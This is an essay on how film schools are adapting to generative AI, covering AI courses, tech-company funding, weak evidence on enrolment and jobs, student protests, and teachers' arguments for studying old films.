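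Contacts are the hardest part of a film school to replace. TheWrap's *How Film Schools Are Bracing for Change* reported that USC's film school employs two former agents to advise students on careers, and that its dean, Elizabeth Daley, estimated its First Jobs programme had placed 1,600 recent alumni in entry-level positions since the pandemic. It put the price of a film education at about $70,000 a year. Paying that much mainly to borrow a camera was already a mistake before generative AI.

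### What the schools have done

Justin Trevor Winters, who teaches screenwriting at Loyola Marymount University, spent a year preparing a course on producing and writing with AI. When it began in autumn 2024, students had no widely available video generator. Sora and Google's tools arrived within months, so he had to rework the course for the spring. TheWrap's *At Film Schools This Fall, AI Is the Hottest Subject* describes New York University students combining Midjourney for concept art, Runway for video and Sora, which OpenAI has since shut down, for rendering.

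The practical problem with hiring "a bunch of techies" is that their knowledge of particular products can go out of date before a student graduates. D.W. Moffett, who chairs film and television at SCAD, called it "absurd" to assume he would know more about AI than a 24-year-old studying it intensively. Rochele Gloor, who helped create the course *AI & Filmmaking: A Critical Exploration*, said in SIGGRAPH's *Rethinking Filmmaking Education Through Generative AI* (2026) that the technology was changing too fast for a fixed curriculum. Her students tested tools together and compared what worked.

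Many schools have gone further since then. New York Film Academy has a Cinematic AI Center that offers a master's degree, a one-year certificate and workshops for teenagers, and promises to teach screenwriting, camera and lighting as well. Emerson College's *AI in the Curriculum* lists a pilot course that takes students from theory to a complete AI-generated short. *On the vanguard* (Goers, 2026) reports that the University of Wisconsin–Stout announced a course in AI-assisted production for summer 2026. The California Institute of the Arts (CalArts) came closer to Schrader's advice when it planned a degree in creative computing, starting in autumn 2026, that begins with two years of coding.

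Technology companies pay for some of the AI training at film schools. In spring 2026 Adobe backed an institute at USC's drama school, where students will reportedly practise scenes opposite deepfaked stars. Runway gave some NYU students almost unlimited use of its video generator. Chapman announced $40,000 in grants from anonymous donors for student films that use AI. No Film School's *The AI Arms Race Hits Film School* accused wealthy companies of paying to win over the young people they hope to replace. That is harsh, but Adobe and Runway do gain future customers, since students who learn on free credits will have to pay for the software after they graduate.

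Jeff Burke, an associate dean at UCLA, has a better reason for schools to get involved. He says universities could help artists shape AI tools, because the best-known ones come from companies whose main business isn't art. Amazon funds a fellowship at UCLA for six thesis projects that use generative AI. At CalArts, Douglas Goodwin teaches with ComfyUI, a program that lets students choose among AI models and adjust each stage of the process. Understanding those stages will still be useful to students when a particular video generator disappears.

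The schools also set limits. NYU's Runway agreement centres on two experimental programmes rather than its main film school, where some teachers see no good use for AI. Gizmodo's *Film Schools Are Embracing AI* reported that DePaul University in Chicago requires students to acknowledge any AI they use in screenwriting and explain why and how. Individual teachers decide whether to allow AI.

### Enrolment and jobs

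Schrader's argument was commercial, so enrolment would be the natural test, but the available figures don't separate film schools that teach AI from those that don't. Winters said his course became the fastest-filling elective at Loyola Marymount's film school. That shows demand among students who had already enrolled, but not whether teaching AI attracts students to a school.

Film schools have other reasons to worry about enrollment. American birth rates fell after the 2008 recession, and studies cited by TheWrap predicted 10% to 15% fewer college-age applicants over the following decade. The most famous film schools will probably still fill their places. Less famous ones have to persuade families to pay $70,000 a year, or $280,000 for a four-year degree, before any financial aid, and whether they offer an AI course matters little compared with that cost.

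The evidence on jobs is more encouraging but weak. Winters said his students had found work at companies including Adobe, Amazon, Google and Runway. He also recalled recommending some talented students to an agent, who said he didn't care about them because they weren't using AI. Emerson College's *New Course Lets Students Experiment with AI on Screen* reports that Aadi Sinha's experience with AI helped him win an internship at a production company. These accounts come from a teacher and a college with courses to promote, and several of the employers make AI tools. To find out whether the courses help, a school would have to compare students who took them with equally able students who didn't.

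AI skills may also help one graduate beat another to a job without adding to the number of jobs, and changing the syllabus will not bring back lost productions. According to a study by the Otis College of Art and Design, employment in traditional entertainment fields fell by 9.1% between 2013 and 2024, and most of that period came before video generators were useful. Filming in Los Angeles has since fallen well below its five-year average. According to Prof G Media's *The 2000 Movie*, Netflix's output of original films has dropped to an eight-year low, and studios have moved spending abroad, where crews are cheaper.

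### Parsons and Barker

Two young directors found another way into cinemas in 2026 by first building audiences with online video, according to *How Hollywood's youngest filmmakers are exposing Gen Z's real problem with AI* (Litman, 2026). Kane Parsons, 20, became the youngest filmmaker to open a film at number one in North America with *Backrooms*, which took more than $270 million worldwide. Curry Barker, 26, made the horror film *Obsession* for $750,000, and it took more than $300 million. Barker had already made years of YouTube sketches and an $800 found-footage horror film, which he released free. Four years at film school cost as much as 350 films on that budget.

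Litman describes them as bypassing the studio pipeline, which is different from bypassing film school. Parsons is the clearer counterexample because he had put off applying to college and taught himself visual effects on what he called "a fairly crummy laptop".

Online video, rather than AI, gave the two directors practice, an audience whose reactions they could see, and eventually the attention of companies that could put a film in cinemas. Parsons dislikes generative AI and won't use it, and both films have human casts. An audience and industry attention are also much of what a film school offers through its classmates and contacts, so in these cases the threat to film schools comes from YouTube. AI might even make YouTube less useful to beginners, because they will find it harder to get noticed if thousands of people can post a polished horror short every week.

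Two hits are also too few to judge anyone's chances by. Most people who post films online never get one into a cinema, and most film graduates never direct a feature, so a student choosing between the two routes would need to know how often each fails. Unknown directors have an unusually good chance in horror because it sells without stars. Someone who wants to make quiet dramas about religious guilt may have more use for a school.

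### What students think

Siegel's professors encouraged her AI thesis film, but many of her fellow students were furious. According to Frank in *AI Wars Hit Film School*, about 30 classmates said nasty things to her face, and two or three people told her to kill herself. They accused her of taking jobs from people who deserved them more. She went on to law school to specialise in AI contracts.

Her case was extreme, but many others have objected to AI at film and art schools. When Chapman invited Tilly Norwood to give a lecture, its film school's Instagram post drew more than 1,000 comments, many calling the move a betrayal of human performers. At CalArts, an animation student started a petition against a new Chanel-funded arts and technology centre whose work includes AI, and 486 students, staff and alumni signed it. The Link's *No CTRL over AI* reported that Concordia University in Montreal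 went ahead with an AI initiative in fine arts despite students' criticism. These protests complicate Schrader's theory, because a school that promotes its AI too heavily could drive away the students it hoped to keep.

Students who join protests and comment online are probably angrier than the rest. Filmmaker Magazine found that many other students used AI in their everyday work without much thought. Winters said more than half of his class began as sceptics but later changed their minds. Goodwin reported less interest among his animation students. The first time he taught the class, about two out of 16 found a use for AI, and the second time, about a third said they would use it.

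Sinha, the Emerson student, said that whether he liked AI "doesn't completely matter" because it had made him more valuable at work. Many students may feel the same. In a Gallup survey cited by Litman, only 22% of Generation Z were excited about AI in April 2026, although that generation leads in using it. Students may therefore fill AI classes that they wish they didn't need to take.

### The teachers' case for old movies

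Many teachers answer that judgement becomes more valuable when images are cheap to make. Ranu Mukherjee, the dean of film and video at CalArts, said students "still need to know what a frame is, how a film moves in time". Moffett is happy to use AI that helps his storytelling but won't let it "become my storytelling". In *AI Challenges Notions Of Film Education* (Banerjee, 2026), B. Narsing Rao, a director in India, said that anyone who finishes a filmmaking course without understanding "the arts and life" is in trouble.

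Teachers have an obvious interest in believing this, and people can develop judgement without paying for a degree, as Parsons evidently did. But it is still a good argument for showing students old films, in film school or elsewhere. Schrader could tell which of ChatGPT's ten ideas were worth filming because he had spent almost sixty years watching, reviewing and making films. A student who asks software for a grieving man will probably get a man in tears, because most films show grief that way. Bresson had his performers show almost no emotion and left the audience to supply the feeling. A student who has never seen this is unlikely to ask for it, and might discard such a face as a mistake if the software produced one.
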